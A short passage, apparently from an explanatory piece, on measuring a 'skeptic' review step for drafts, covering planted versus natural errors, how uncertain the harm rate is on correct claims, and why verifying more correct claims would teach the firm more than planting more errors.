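The comparison may flatter the skeptic even then, because planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones.

The harm rate needs the largest sample because small changes in it have large effects on good drafts. With eight of 200 correct claims spoiled, the true harm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. At a repair rate of 55%, the skeptic's version could then start to damage drafts at an accuracy as low as 88% or as high as 96%. The firm would learn more from verifying another few hundred correct claims than from planting another 40 errors.
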